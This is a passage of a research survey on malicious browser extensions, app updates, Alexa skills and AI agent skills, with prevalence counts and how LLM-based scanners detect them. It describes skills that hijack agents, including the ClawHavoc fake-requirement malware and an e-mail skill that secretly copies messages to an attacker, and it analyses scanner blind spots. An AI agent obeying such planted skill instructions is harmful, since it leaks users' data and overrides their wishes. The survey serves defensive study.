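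Pantelaios and colleagues could not measure recall. They checked 100 extensions from groups without a known malicious member and found nothing wrong, but a sample of 100 can easily miss malware that makes up 1% of a population. In the store at the time, which had 176,609 extensions, 1% would have been more than 1,700. The method also can't assess extensions with only one version, which made up 57% of the collection.

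The method's larger weakness is that it recognises only attacks that resemble a known one. ShadyPanda's five extensions all received identical malware, so their updates would probably have been grouped together. But nobody would have had reason to examine that group until at least one of the five had been exposed. Pantelaios and colleagues also exclude attackers who patiently adjust their code to avoid detection. They argue that such attackers would need the same data to predict how their updates would be grouped, and would lose their accounts after repeated failures.

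Some attackers now vary their code, web domains and developer details so that researchers can't link their extensions. Olsson (2026), in *Time Is of the Essence*, proposes linking them by the timing of their updates instead, because extensions that one group manages may follow a common update pattern even if they share no code. Attackers could presumably stagger their updates, but that would slow down a large campaign.

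### New owners and stolen accounts

A publisher's good record is little assurance if someone else now controls the extension. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) describes The Great Suspender, a popular extension whose developer sold it to a buyer who then added malicious code in an update. In 2018, according to Pantelaios and colleagues, attackers hijacked the developer account of Mega, a file-sharing service, and used its official extension to steal the keys to people's cryptocurrency wallets. Seetharam and colleagues also cite a 2024 campaign in which attackers sent targeted phishing messages to extension developers and used the stolen accounts to distribute malicious updates.

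Sometimes the original developer keeps control of an extension but accepts payment from a company to include code that collects data or inserts advertisements. Pantelaios and colleagues found three extensions using one such company's service. One had 17,000 users and exposed them to malicious advertising for more than two weeks before it was removed.

These cases cause problems for any system that relies on reputation, as Google's WebEval partly did. A sale may be visible to the store, but a buyer who acquires the whole developer account can keep the old name, and a hijacker has every reason to keep it. A change of name is weak evidence in any case, since many harmless extensions have had one.

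### Apps that changed after Apple approved them

Phone app stores have the same problem on a larger scale. Apple (2026) says that in 2025 it removed nearly 59,000 apps that it had approved as ordinary games or utilities, such as a puzzle or a calculator, and that later changed to commit financial fraud. Myle reports in *Apple Blocked $11 Billion in App Store Fraud* that this was three times the 2024 number. The increase could be due to more fraud, better detection or both.

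Apple also rejected over 22,000 submissions in 2025 for containing hidden or undocumented features. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 59,000, because Apple rejects submissions for many other reasons and may have approved some of the removed apps in earlier years. Still, changes after approval seem to be at least as serious a problem for Apple as hidden features in new submissions.

Apple does check updates. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Apple received more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over two million, including nearly 800,000 updates. Its automated tools flag possible problems in changes for human reviewers. Some of the 59,000 apps must have changed through a bad update that passed these checks, or changed without one. The total doesn't show how many changed each way, how long the apps stayed available or how many people were cheated.

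### Changes on a server

An extension or app can change without an update if it takes code or instructions from a server. Google has tried to prevent this in Chrome with Manifest V3, its current rules for extensions, which forbid them to run code from a remote server. All of an extension's code must therefore be in the package, where reviewers can examine it. But Seetharam and colleagues find that attackers have adapted to these rules.

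The rules also let extensions fetch data, a gap that is hard to close because many honest extensions need to do this, for example to show a weather forecast. In its follow-up report, Koi describes four extensions that download configuration details that control their behaviour from a server. The operators can change what an extension does by editing those details, without changing the package in the store. Some of the extensions Koi studied also downloaded and ran remote code despite the restrictions.

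### What Alexa could say after certification

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, is the closest early parallel to an agent that uses skills. Outside developers have been able to add programs to it since 2015. Amazon also calls these programs skills, though they work differently from agent skills. Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues studied 90,194 Alexa skills from Amazon's stores in seven countries in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021).

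When someone says "Alexa, open daily quotes", Amazon's servers turn the speech into text and match it to a type of request that the developer has registered. Amazon passes the request to a program on a server that the developer chooses, and Alexa reads the program's reply aloud. Amazon keeps mostly a list of request types and sample phrases, and the developer can rewrite the program that produces the replies at any time.

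Before listing an Alexa skill, Amazon certified it by checking that it followed Amazon's policies, that its voice commands worked, that its basic functions matched its description, and that the developer's server rejected requests that didn't come from Amazon. The skill had to be certified again if the developer later changed its registered requests or other settings, but not if the developer changed the program on the server.

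Lentzsch and colleagues tested this gap with their own trip planner. After Amazon certified it, they changed it to ask for the user's phone number, supposedly to text the itinerary. The certified version already had an unused ability to accept a phone number, and Amazon had not objected. The researchers collected no user data and reported their findings to Amazon, which was still investigating when the study appeared.

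Amazon had a permission system for phone numbers, addresses and other personal details, but a skill could get around it by asking the user aloud. The researchers found 166 skills that asked for a name, an e-mail address, a phone number or a location in this way, and 99 of them had no privacy policy. Users may not have realised that a third party was asking, because Alexa uses the same voice for Amazon's own skills and everybody else's. The researchers also published skills under the developer names Microsoft, Samsung and Ring, but Amazon stopped them when they tried Philips. They attribute the inconsistency to different employees checking by hand.

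The trip planner proves that an attack after certification was possible, but not that criminals were using it. Outsiders would have struggled to find out because the code of Alexa skills runs in the cloud. *SkillVet* (2021), another study of these skills, had to treat them as black boxes for this reason. Researchers can download and compare two versions of a browser extension, but only the developer has the earlier versions of a program on a private server.

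Alexa users had some protection that agent users lack, because a dishonest Alexa skill of this kind still had to persuade a person to say something. An agent that reads altered instructions from a server may carry them out without anyone seeing them.

### When a check has to happen

A single check before listing could solve only one of these problems, dormant code, because at least the trigger is already in the package. Running the package for longer is a poor way to find it. Koi found an extension that waited three days and then acted on only about 10% of page loads, and an attacker who learned that a store tested for a week could wait for a month. The reviewer has to read the hidden part or force it to run.

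Stores should check each update before it reaches users, because browsers install updates without asking. It makes sense to compare the update with the last approved version, and to spend more effort on extensions with more users. Publishers with long clean records shouldn't get a lighter check, because ShadyPanda used such a record as part of its attack. When a store confirms a new kind of malicious update, it should also search its old updates for similar ones, as Pantelaios and colleagues did.

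When an extension or app is sold, the store has a natural opportunity to review it again. It could treat the buyer as a new developer, since Google already gives new developers closer attention. There is no similar opportunity when an account is hijacked, so the store's best chance is to catch the first update the hijacker sends.

Scheduled inspections can't reliably catch a change made on a server, because the publisher can make it an hour after one inspection and reverse it before the next, or send inspectors something different from what users get. A store can keep testing listed products under ordinary conditions, which will catch some of these changes, but only after users have been exposed. The stricter option is to refuse products that depend on outside material the store can't review. Google could apply that rule to extensions because a browser can usually distinguish code from data.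 It would be much harder to apply to agents, which can take any text they fetch as an instruction.

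## How many agent skills are malicious, and why do the counts differ?

Skill marketplaces opened with few of the checks that browser extension and phone app stores had developed over the years, and criminals were using the marketplaces within months. Published estimates of the share of bad skills range from about 0.1% to more than 40%.

Counts differ even among three early audits of the same marketplace, ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) reports 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then listed. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), who work for the security company Snyk, confirmed 76 among 3,984 in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*. *ClawdPwned* counted 49 "likely malicious" skills among 2,556. The table adds four later or larger counts. The figure of 206 appears twice by coincidence.

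| Source | Date of data | Marketplace | Malicious | Share | Definition and method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | early February 2026 | ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% | Malware or theft; an AI agent audited every skill and a researcher validated each finding |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February 2026 | mainly ClawHub | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% | Malware or theft; people confirmed some of the skills that scanners flagged |
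| *ClawdPwned* | early 2026 | ClawHub | 49 of 2,556 | 1.9% | "Likely malicious", judged against a general list of LLM security risks |
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% | Intentional abuse; pattern search, sandbox, then two reviewers |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May 2026 | ClawHub | 206 of 67,453 | 0.31% | An LLM's "malicious" verdict |
| Etteib and colleagues | first half of 2026 | Lobehub, ClawHub, Skills.sh | 131 of 134,934 | 0.10% | Harm to the user or agent; LLM detector, then two reviewers |
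| *Beyond Maliciousness* | July and August 2026 | skillsmp.com, ClawHub | 206 of 6,309 | 3.3% | A model's threat score above a threshold |

Koi and Snyk examined much the same skills within days of each other, so changes in the marketplace can't explain much of the gap between Koi's count of 341 malicious skills and Snyk's 76. Koi's researcher validated every finding, which must have been easier because nearly all of them followed one template. At Snyk, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues didn't have time to review everything their scanners had flagged, so their 76 includes only the skills they confirmed. The scanners found at least one critical problem in each of 534 skills, so all 341 of Koi's could be among them.

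*ClawdPwned* used the OWASP LLM Top 10, a widely used list of security weaknesses in applications built on language models. The list is a poor test of intent because a careless publisher can produce most of these weaknesses. One of the 49 skills uses multiple accounts to manipulate votes on a social network, which makes it an offensive tool rather than a case of hidden intent.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

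Koi attributed 335 of the 341 skills to one attack, which it named ClawHavoc. Its audit was public by 3 February 2026, when Underhill (2026) reported it in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub*. The first known malicious uploads came only days earlier, in a wave that OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* dates to 27–29 January.

In this attack, users installed what looked like a cryptocurrency tracker or a video summariser with professional documentation. The documentation falsely listed another program as a requirement, with directions for getting it, and that program was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which takes passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals can rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month. Because the malware was on an outside server, the skill itself could contain little more than harmless-looking text.

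The publisher used many disguises. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 skills with names similar to that of ClawHub's own command-line tool, meant to catch people who mistyped that name. Later additions included fake security scanners. The six malicious skills outside the campaign used other methods. Two offered a working prediction-market search, with a backdoor in the middle of hundreds of lines of ordinary code.

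Most of the harmful instructions in ClawHavoc were not well hidden. OpenSourceMalware found the first within minutes, and many were in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md. ClawHavoc is therefore better evidence of how little the marketplace reviewed skills than of how hard they are to review. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, marketplaces began scanning skills automatically after reports of such attacks.

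By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700, so the share had fallen to under 8%. Higher figures still circulate. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March statement by Cisco that the campaign had planted over 800 skills, "roughly 20% of the registry". That implies a registry of about 4,000, close to Snyk's total on 3 February, so the percentage seems to come from dividing a later count by an earlier total. *SkillGate* (2026) also gives roughly 20%, but its count of 1,184 malicious packages implies a registry of about 5,900. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, cites an estimate by Bitdefender that 17% of the skills it analysed in the platform's first few weeks were malicious. That is more plausible for a small marketplace in the middle of an attack, but it is weak evidence about later months.

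Without ClawHavoc, Koi's audit would have found six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%, so a single attacker with a template raised the rate about fiftyfold. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners, is similarly concentrated, with 607 of its 703 real-world examples using a fake requirement like ClawHavoc's. A scanner that recognised only this trick could do very well on such a collection yet miss most other kinds of attack.

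### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu and colleagues wanted to separate confirmed attacks from suspected ones. In January 2026 they downloaded 98,380 skills through skills.rest and skillsmp.com and examined them in three stages.

In the first stage, the researchers searched for 14 patterns drawn from documented attacks and a pilot study. These included collecting passwords and downloading and running outside code. Text matching worked for scripts, but instructions can express the same thing in many ways, so the researchers also had GPT-5.2 read each SKILL.md for hidden directives, attempts to override the user and subtler steering of the agent. This stage left 4,287 candidates, 4.4% of the total.

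The researchers then ran every candidate in a sandbox that recorded network traffic, file changes and requests to the operating system. They planted fake passwords and keys to see whether a skill would send them anywhere. They ran each skill three to five times with different inputs and a 60-second limit. Of the 4,287 candidates, 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented server.

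Finally, two researchers independently examined the logs and code of all 762 and compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation. They confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools that handle sensitive material, such as password managers and security-testing programs.

The 157 skills fall mainly into two types. The 110 "data thieves" download and run outside code, usually to collect passwords and other secrets. The 16 "agent hijackers" use text to override the agent's rules or keep the user uninformed. One, an e-mail skill, told the agent to copy every message to the attacker without mentioning it. Only eight skills combined the two methods, far fewer than expected by chance, and the remaining 23 used neither. A marketplace that monitors only programs would therefore miss most hijackers, even though it would catch many data thieves.

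One actor was behind 85 of the 157 skills, or 54.1%. Each of the 85 impersonated a different brand, but all shared 26 identical lines, including a promise never to transmit the user's credentials. Without this actor, the rate would fall from 0.16% to 0.07%. Comparing new uploads with known malware, as Moreno and colleagues proposed for browser extensions, would have exposed most of this group once anyone had identified one member.

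Liu and colleagues reported all 157 skills to the marketplaces, which removed 147 of them (93.6%) within 30 days. The removals give some support to the researchers' labels, since the maintainers reviewed the reports themselves. The researchers treat this support as independent, but the maintainers already knew what the researchers had concluded and had little to lose by removing an obscure skill. Because both marketplaces are indexes, the publishers' files may have stayed online after the removals.

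The confirmed cases are probably real, but 157 is a minimum, because the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched none of their patterns. The sandbox also missed some attacks among the candidates it did run. To estimate how many, two researchers read 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and judged 1.9% to be real attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. At that rate, the 4,130 would include about 78 more attacks, bringing the overall share of malicious skills to 0.24%.

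In the same check, the researchers found that 93.2% of the 413 skills contained "dormant triggers" that had not activated within 60 seconds. They don't establish how many of those triggers were hostile. It is very unlikely that all of them were, because harmless programs often use delays too, as Pantelaios and Kapravelos found with browser extensions. But if they were, more than 4% of the whole collection would be malicious, over 25 times the published figure. The number of skills in doubt is therefore far larger than the number confirmed malicious.

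### Seven scanners and two marketplaces

The marketplaces' own scanners flag far more skills. In March 2026 they marked 46.8% of the skills on ClawHub as suspicious, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Holzbauer and colleagues doubted these figures and investigated them by collecting 238,180 distinct skills from the three marketplaces and GitHub. They gathered the results of five scanners that ClawHub and Skills.sh already used, and added two more. Cisco's Skill Scanner applies fixed rules and traces how data moves through code, while an analyser built on GPT-5.3 answers 25 set questions about each skill.

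| Scanner | Share failed on ClawHub | Share failed on Skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's own scanner | 41.9% | not used |
| GPT-5.3 analyser | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | not used |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 16.7% | 14.0% |
| Agent Trust Hub | not used | 13.8% |
| Snyk | not used | 7.7% |
| Socket | not used | 3.8% |

A high rate and a low rate could both be reasonable if the stricter scanners have a lower threshold for flagging a skill. Most of the skills that Socket fails would then also fail the GPT-5.3 analyser. To test for overlap, the researchers took the 27,111 skills on Skills.sh that all five of the marketplace's scanners had examined. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them. Of those, 6,032 (72%) were flagged by only one scanner, and 33 were flagged by all five.

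The scanners also disagree when compared in pairs. The GPT-5.3 analyser flagged a third of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged, but Cisco's scanner flagged only a tenth of the skills that the GPT-5.3 analyser did. Some of this overlap is probably coincidence, because the GPT-5.3 analyser flagged more than a quarter of all the skills it checked on Skills.sh. The scanners are evidently detecting different things, so their rates can't all be estimates of the same number.

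The percentage also depends on whether skills or repositories are counted. On Skills.sh, 19% of skills were flagged by at least one of the marketplace's scanners. But one repository, a publisher's folder of files on GitHub, can hold many skills, and 46% of repositories contained at least one flagged skill. The figure was 61% among repositories with a skill that people had installed more than 1,000 times. These repositories tend to be large collections, so they have more chances to include a flagged skill.

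Holzbauer and colleagues then checked whether the surrounding repository could show that some of these flags were false alarms. A skill that reads cloud passwords looks less suspicious inside an established project for managing cloud servers. They started with skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own analyser had rated as seriously suspicious. Some skills appear in several repositories, so they counted each pairing of a skill and a repository, which gave 8,153 pairs. They randomly sampled 3,000 pairs and could download the repositories for 2,887. An LLM then read parts of each repository and judged whether its purpose, code and documentation fitted the skill, and whether the repository itself looked malicious.

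Of the 2,887 combinations that two scanners had already flagged, only 15 (0.52%) involved a suspicious repository that was not a security tool. The study's 0.52% figure is therefore not the share of all skills that are malicious. It also excludes ClawHub, where ClawHavoc took place, because skills there have no GitHub repository to examine.

The result is good evidence that most of the alarms were false, and two people who inspected 18 of the repositories by hand judged all of them benign. The result is weaker evidence about the skills themselves, because an attacker who writes both a skill and its repository can make them match, and a respectable repository can hold one bad skill among hundreds. The LLM also read only the first part of at most three code files from each repository.

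### What ClawHub's 206 malicious verdicts mean

Koc and colleagues released data from the ClawHub marketplace's own review system. ClawScan, ClawHub's LLM reviewer, classified 41,743 of the 67,453 skills as clean, 25,504 as suspicious and 206 as malicious. Each verdict comes with the results of the three scanners that feed ClawScan: VirusTotal, a static analyser and SkillSpector.

The three scanners together flagged 35,600 skills, more than half of the marketplace. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468 skills were flagged by all three. For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was between 0.045 and 0.082 for the three pairs, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

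Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners' results differ because each scanner examines a different part of a skill. VirusTotal, which looks for known malware, flagged 73% of the skills judged malicious but 13% of those judged suspicious. SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions, flagged 75% of the suspicious skills but 7% of the malicious ones. The static analyser flagged about 12% of each group.

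The explanation is sensible, but the 7% is misleading because SkillSpector had no result for 192 of the 206 malicious skills. It flagged all 14 that it had results for. Perhaps some skills never reached SkillSpector because another check had already identified them as malicious. The data show that SkillSpector raises many concerns that VirusTotal doesn't, but they can't show that it is bad at finding malware.

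The final verdicts need even more care because an LLM issued them. Koc and colleagues call them silver labels, meaning useful labels that no person has confirmed, and warn that they are not "ground truth", the human-checked answers against which a scanner could be marked. Another model, or the same model with different instructions, might classify many skills differently. SkillSpector also relies partly on an LLM, and ClawScan receives its results, so the two may agree only because they judge skills in similar ways. For these reasons the researchers decline to estimate how common malicious skills are, and they advise against using data such as the 206 of 67,453 count as a prevalence figure.

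The malicious verdict also covers more than hidden intent. One of the 206 skills is an offensive tool for browser automation that openly advertises ways to get past websites' bot checks. None of the three scanners had flagged 50 of the 206, and for those ClawScan relied on the publisher's history, the listing's details and other moderation records.

The suspicious group is even more mixed. It includes a genuine controller for Roku television devices, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, that doesn't properly disclose that it can also take commands through a messaging service. A clean verdict also doesn't mean that a skill is low-risk. ClawScan passed a skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer because it disclosed what it did, even though SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100.

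Timing partly explains why ClawHub's 0.3% is so far below Koi's 12%. Koi counted before the marketplace cleaned up, whereas the May data include only skills that were still public. Browser stores showed a similar difference between new submissions and established listings. Scanners and their settings also change. VirusTotal failed 36% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned in March but flagged only 8% of the marketplace in May, although the two studies may not have counted the same results as failures.

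### Malice and risk

Some counts cover only malicious skills, which are meant to do harm, while others cover risky skills, which could do harm whatever their publishers intended. *Beyond Maliciousness* measured both in the same set of 6,309 skills, and ran all but three of them in a sandbox rather than only those that looked suspicious. A language model judged 206 skills malicious and another 132 suspicious, together 5.4% of the set. Notable risks, such as access to private data combined with a way to send it out, were present in 49%.

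Every skill that the model judged malicious or suspicious also had at least a medium level of risk. But the model judged 1,306 of the 1,621 skills in the top two risk levels, about four in five, to be benign. A marketplace could therefore use risk to decide which skills to examine first, but if it removed every skill in those two levels, most of them would be ones the model had judged benign.

The study's 5.4% is also much higher than the shares that human reviewers have confirmed. On skillsmp.com alone, 6.6% of its sample showed some sign of a threat, whereas Liu and colleagues had confirmed 0.19% there seven months earlier. Part of the gap comes from how threats are defined, since openly offensive tools made up about a third of the skills with a threat signal. The sample also left out the most popular and the least used skills, and one publisher supplied 266 of the listings. Most importantly,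 the verdicts are model scores, and human reviewers were still checking the flagged skills. When the researchers rescanned 89 skills, only 84% got the same verdict.

They did complete a check for missed threats, reading 140 randomly chosen skills labeled benign in full, and found none. That is reassuring, but it can't exclude a miss rate of up to about 2%, which would mean more than 100 missed skills in the benign group.

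Human reviewers also find the boundary difficult. Two members of Etteib and colleagues' team examined 359 skills that their detector had flagged. They classed 131 as malicious, 80 as offensive tools and 27 as false alarms, and could not settle the other 121. Including the offensive tools and disputed skills would raise the count from 131 to 332. Neither total includes malicious skills that the detector missed.

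Several of the larger published percentages measure risk rather than confirmed malice. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (Hu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub had labelled more than 30% of the 26,502 skills collected from it as suspicious or malicious. Many of the publishers with the most flagged skills were companies with no hostile purpose that had published a lot of powerful tools. *SkillsMetric* (2026) scored the text of 138,133 skills by fixed rules and flagged 1.75%, but the skills with the highest scores were mostly legitimate security tools. Snyk's figure of 13.4% for skills with a critical problem also measures risk, because its scanners count a download from an unfamiliar source as critical even without a confirmed attack.

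The counts by Koi, Snyk, Liu and colleagues, and Etteib and colleagues measure malice, because people examined the skills for deliberate harm. All four are minimums. For the two counts of 206, a machine classified the skills as malicious. The 49 in *ClawdPwned* fall between malice and risk. The scanners' fail rates and ClawHub's 37.8% rate of suspicious verdicts measure risk, so they don't show what share of skills are malware.

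The human-checked counts suggest that roughly 0.1% to 0.3% of skills in a large marketplace are malicious between campaigns, plus whatever the reviewers missed. The ClawHavoc campaign pushed ClawHub's rate above 10% in about a week. This changes how reliable a reviewer's flags are. A hypothetical reviewer with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 13% at the rate Liu and colleagues found, and about 92% at the rate in Koi's first audit.

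## How accurately do LLM reviewers identify malicious skills?

The reviewer in those calculations was hypothetical. Real LLM reviewers often reach 90% recall on test collections, but most also flag 6% to 25% of benign skills. That is far too many for a marketplace where perhaps one skill in several hundred is malicious.

### What the model reads and what it has to decide

An LLM reviewer is usually a general-purpose language model with a fixed prompt. *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical one. Its prompt tells the model to act as a security reviewer, defines three verdicts (benign, suspicious and malicious) and sets out rules for scoring risk. The prompt then presents the skill, with labels showing which parts are instructions, code, settings and tool definitions, and specifies an answer format that includes a list of findings, several scores,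 a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. The confidence is the model's own estimate, and the researchers have not checked whether verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time.

The model reads the skill without running it. If a skill is too long, the software gives the model only part of it, cutting code before instructions.

The model mainly compares a skill's advertised purpose with what the skill does. Hossain and colleagues split this comparison into five checks, following the format of ClawHub's reviews. The model checks whether the skill's abilities match its advertised purpose, whether its instructions stay within that task, whether it installs further code, how it handles passwords, and whether it makes lasting changes or takes extra authority. The harmless `meeting-minutes` skill should pass all five. If its instructions also told the agent to upload the notes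 to the publisher, it should fail the first two.

Real skills are often harder to judge. One called `windows-control` is described as providing basic control of a Windows desktop, but it can also read the screen and respond to dialog boxes. The reviewer in *SkillVetBench* rated it malicious with high confidence, while ClawHub rated it suspicious with medium confidence. ClawHub's milder verdict seems more defensible, because any desktop-automation tool would need many of the capabilities that the *SkillVetBench* reviewer flagged.

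A score can make this problem worse if it measures risk. Hossain and colleagues have the model rate five things from 0 to 3: how easily a user's text can redirect the skill (R), how sensitive its data is (D), how hard its actions are to undo (U), how far harm could spread (S), and how much danger it adds in combination with other skills (C). A formula converts these ratings into a score out of 10:

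risk = (2R + 1.5D + 1.5U + 2S + 2C) ÷ 2.7

In the researchers' example, a skill that deletes emails at the user's request is rated 3, 2, 3, 1 and 2. Its score is 7.2, which counts as high risk, although nothing in the example suggests bad intent. The researchers therefore report the verdict separately from the score.

Commercial scanners have their own rules for deciding whether to block a skill. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined six scanners, four of which marketplaces use. Cisco's Skill Scanner sends the whole skill to a model in one prompt, adds the model's findings to those from its fixed rules, and blocks the skill if any finding is high or critical. SkillSpector has a model examine each file for three kinds of problem, then runs a second check that discards findings it can't confirm. It blocks the skill if the total severity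 of the remaining findings exceeds a set threshold. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard starts each skill at 100 points and subtracts points for each finding. One serious finding is enough to lower the score to 60, the level at which the researchers counted a skill as blocked.

Whether the LLM can overrule a scanner's fixed rules affects accuracy as much as the choice of model does. Yang and colleagues tested scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. Adding an LLM to Cisco's scanner raised recall from 36% to between 88% and 95%, depending on the model. But the LLM can't overrule that scanner's fixed rules, so it couldn't lower the false-positive rate, which rose from 12% to about 17%. In SkillSpector, where the LLM can dismiss a finding, the false-positive rate fell from 17% to 7% with one model but rose to 22% with another.

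### One reading, several stages or a panel

Cisco's design is the simplest, with an LLM reading each skill once. *SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026) uses three stages, so that expensive models review only the skills that cheaper checks can't clear.

The first stage uses about 60 text patterns, an analysis of the code, and details such as whether the skill's name resembles a popular one. It costs almost nothing, and on ClawHub it cleared about 86% of skills. In the second stage, a model called Kimi 2.5 answers four separate questions about each remaining skill:

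- Do the instructions match the stated purpose? (weight 0.35)
- Does the purpose justify the permissions? (0.25)
- Does the skill conceal anything or bypass safeguards? (0.25)
- Do the scripts match SKILL.md? (0.15)

Each answer is a score from 0 to 1. If the weighted total is at least 0.4, the skill goes to a panel of three models from three other companies. When all three agree, their verdict is final. Otherwise they read one another's evidence and vote again. Two "malicious" votes are then enough to classify the skill as malicious, but a skill with only two "safe" votes goes to a person for review.

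Hou and Yang tested the system on 55 malicious and 335 benign skills.

| Stages used | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap checks | 100% | 31.6% | 34.2% |
| Cheap checks and four questions | 100% | 8.4% | 66.3% |
| All three stages | 94.5% | 1.5% | 91.2% |

The panel cleared 23 of the 28 remaining false alarms, but it also cleared three malicious skills. Clearing a skill requires a unanimous vote, so all three models must have misjudged the same three skills. Models from different companies evidently share some blind spots. Sending split votes to a person did help, because one of those four skills was malicious and a simple majority would have released it.

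These results probably overstate accuracy a little. Hou and Yang chose the threshold for SkillSieve's first stage after seeing that no malicious skill in the same test collection scored below 0.35, so that stage's perfect recall partly reflects this choice. When Hossain and colleagues ran SkillSieve on 78 other malicious skills, it caught 85%, still more than the 74% caught by a single LLM given no examples.

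Hossain and colleagues report that their own reviewer caught all 78 malicious skills and wrongly flagged none of the 22 benign ones. However, they also report a precision of 0.96, which would mean about three false alarms, or a false-positive rate of about 14%.

Yang and colleagues compared twelve combinations of scanner and model and found that those processing more text were, if anything, slightly less accurate, so more elaborate designs are not always better.

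### Adding evidence from a sandbox

None of the reviewers described so far runs the skill. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to do so. They collected 700 skills, used 560 to develop their system, and kept 140 (80 malicious and 60 benign) for the final test.

Their full pipeline first searches a skill's files for suspicious patterns using 58,674 fixed rules. Then an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 tries the skill out in an isolated container for up to five minutes. The agent carries out only the harmless steps, skipping any dangerous ones and recording why. Monitoring software logs the programs, network connections and file changes. Finally, a group of models led by Qwen3.5 122B reviews the skill and all this evidence to determine whether the skill is malicious.

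The researchers summarise accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high. The table compares the full pipeline with existing scanners and with versions of the pipeline given less evidence.

| Reviewer | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Recall | Benign skills flagged (of 60) | F1 |
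|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor (fixed rules) | 26 | 0.33 | 17 | 0.42 |
| YARA (fixed rules) | 73 | 0.91 | 49 | 0.72 |
| Cisco's scanner without an LLM | 73 | 0.91 | 33 | 0.79 |
| Cisco's scanner with an LLM | 68 | 0.85 | 40 | 0.72 |
| Pipeline, skill text only | 54 | 0.68 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Pipeline, text and static findings | 28 | 0.35 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Pipeline, text and sandbox evidence | 63 | 0.79 | 5 | 0.85 |
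| Full pipeline | 68 | 0.85 | 5 | 0.89 |

The full pipeline caught the same number of malicious skills as Cisco's scanner with an LLM, but raised five false alarms compared with Cisco's 40. Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair to Cisco. They ran Cisco's scanner with Qwen3:8B, a model small enough for a good laptop, while their own system used a model about fifteen times larger for its main decisions. When Yang and colleagues tested Cisco's scanner on other skills with better models, it flagged 17% or 18% of benign skills, compared with 67% in Truong-Le and colleagues' test.

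The same models make the decision in all four versions of the pipeline, which makes the versions easier to compare. Sandbox evidence raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.85 by increasing recall and removing 16 of the 21 false alarms. Adding static findings to the sandbox evidence raised it to 0.89. Without sandbox evidence, however, static findings reduced F1 from 0.70 to 0.50, because the models flagged so few skills that they missed 52 of the 80 malicious ones.

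But running the skill may not account for all of the increase to 0.85. The sandbox evidence includes Claude Opus 4.8's notes on which instructions it refused to follow and why, so a second and probably stronger model had already read the skill and picked out its dangerous parts. The pipeline is meant to separate what the agent wrote from what the monitoring software recorded. Measuring the benefit of running the skill would require another version in which Opus only read it.

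One of the five false alarms was `research-lookup`, a skill that installs a vendor's program and uses a key to log in to an online service. Both steps are normal for such a tool. Yang and colleagues found the same weakness in other scanners, where access to passwords, settings or similar local data accounted for 36% of the findings behind false alarms. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its key to the company that issued it.

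The benign labels are also uncertain. Two-thirds of the benign skills in the collection came from a public list that the researchers hadn't checked for malware, so some of the skills counted as false alarms could be malicious. They ran each skill in the sandbox only once, and another run might produce different evidence.

### Showing the model less

Etteib and colleagues instead gave the reviewer only a few passages from each skill. Their detector, Locate-and-Judge, first divides a skill into passages at its headings, paragraphs, list items and code blocks. It then gives the skill to a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and asks it to identify which instructions determine how an agent should behave, but not to judge whether the skill is malicious.

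The detector measures the small model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much the model draws on each part of a text, and ignores its answer. For each token in the skill, the detector averages the attention the token receives from the end of the prompt across the model's last four layers. A passage's score is the sum of its tokens' averages. The five highest-scoring passages go to a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which sees each one with a little of the surrounding text and rates how suspicious it is. The detector flags the skill if any of these ratings exceeds a threshold.

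The method assumes that an instruction can't hijack an agent unless the agent's model attends to it. *RouteGuard* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this. When a malicious passage misdirected a model, the model's attention shifted towards that passage, and larger shifts were associated with more harmful output.

In the laboratory test, this ranking put the planted instruction in the top ten passages for 20 of the 21 malicious skills (a Hit@10 of 0.95). DeepSeek then judged those ten passages for each skill and flagged only 12 of the skills. In at least eight of the nine skills it missed, DeepSeek had therefore received the planted instruction but did not flag it.

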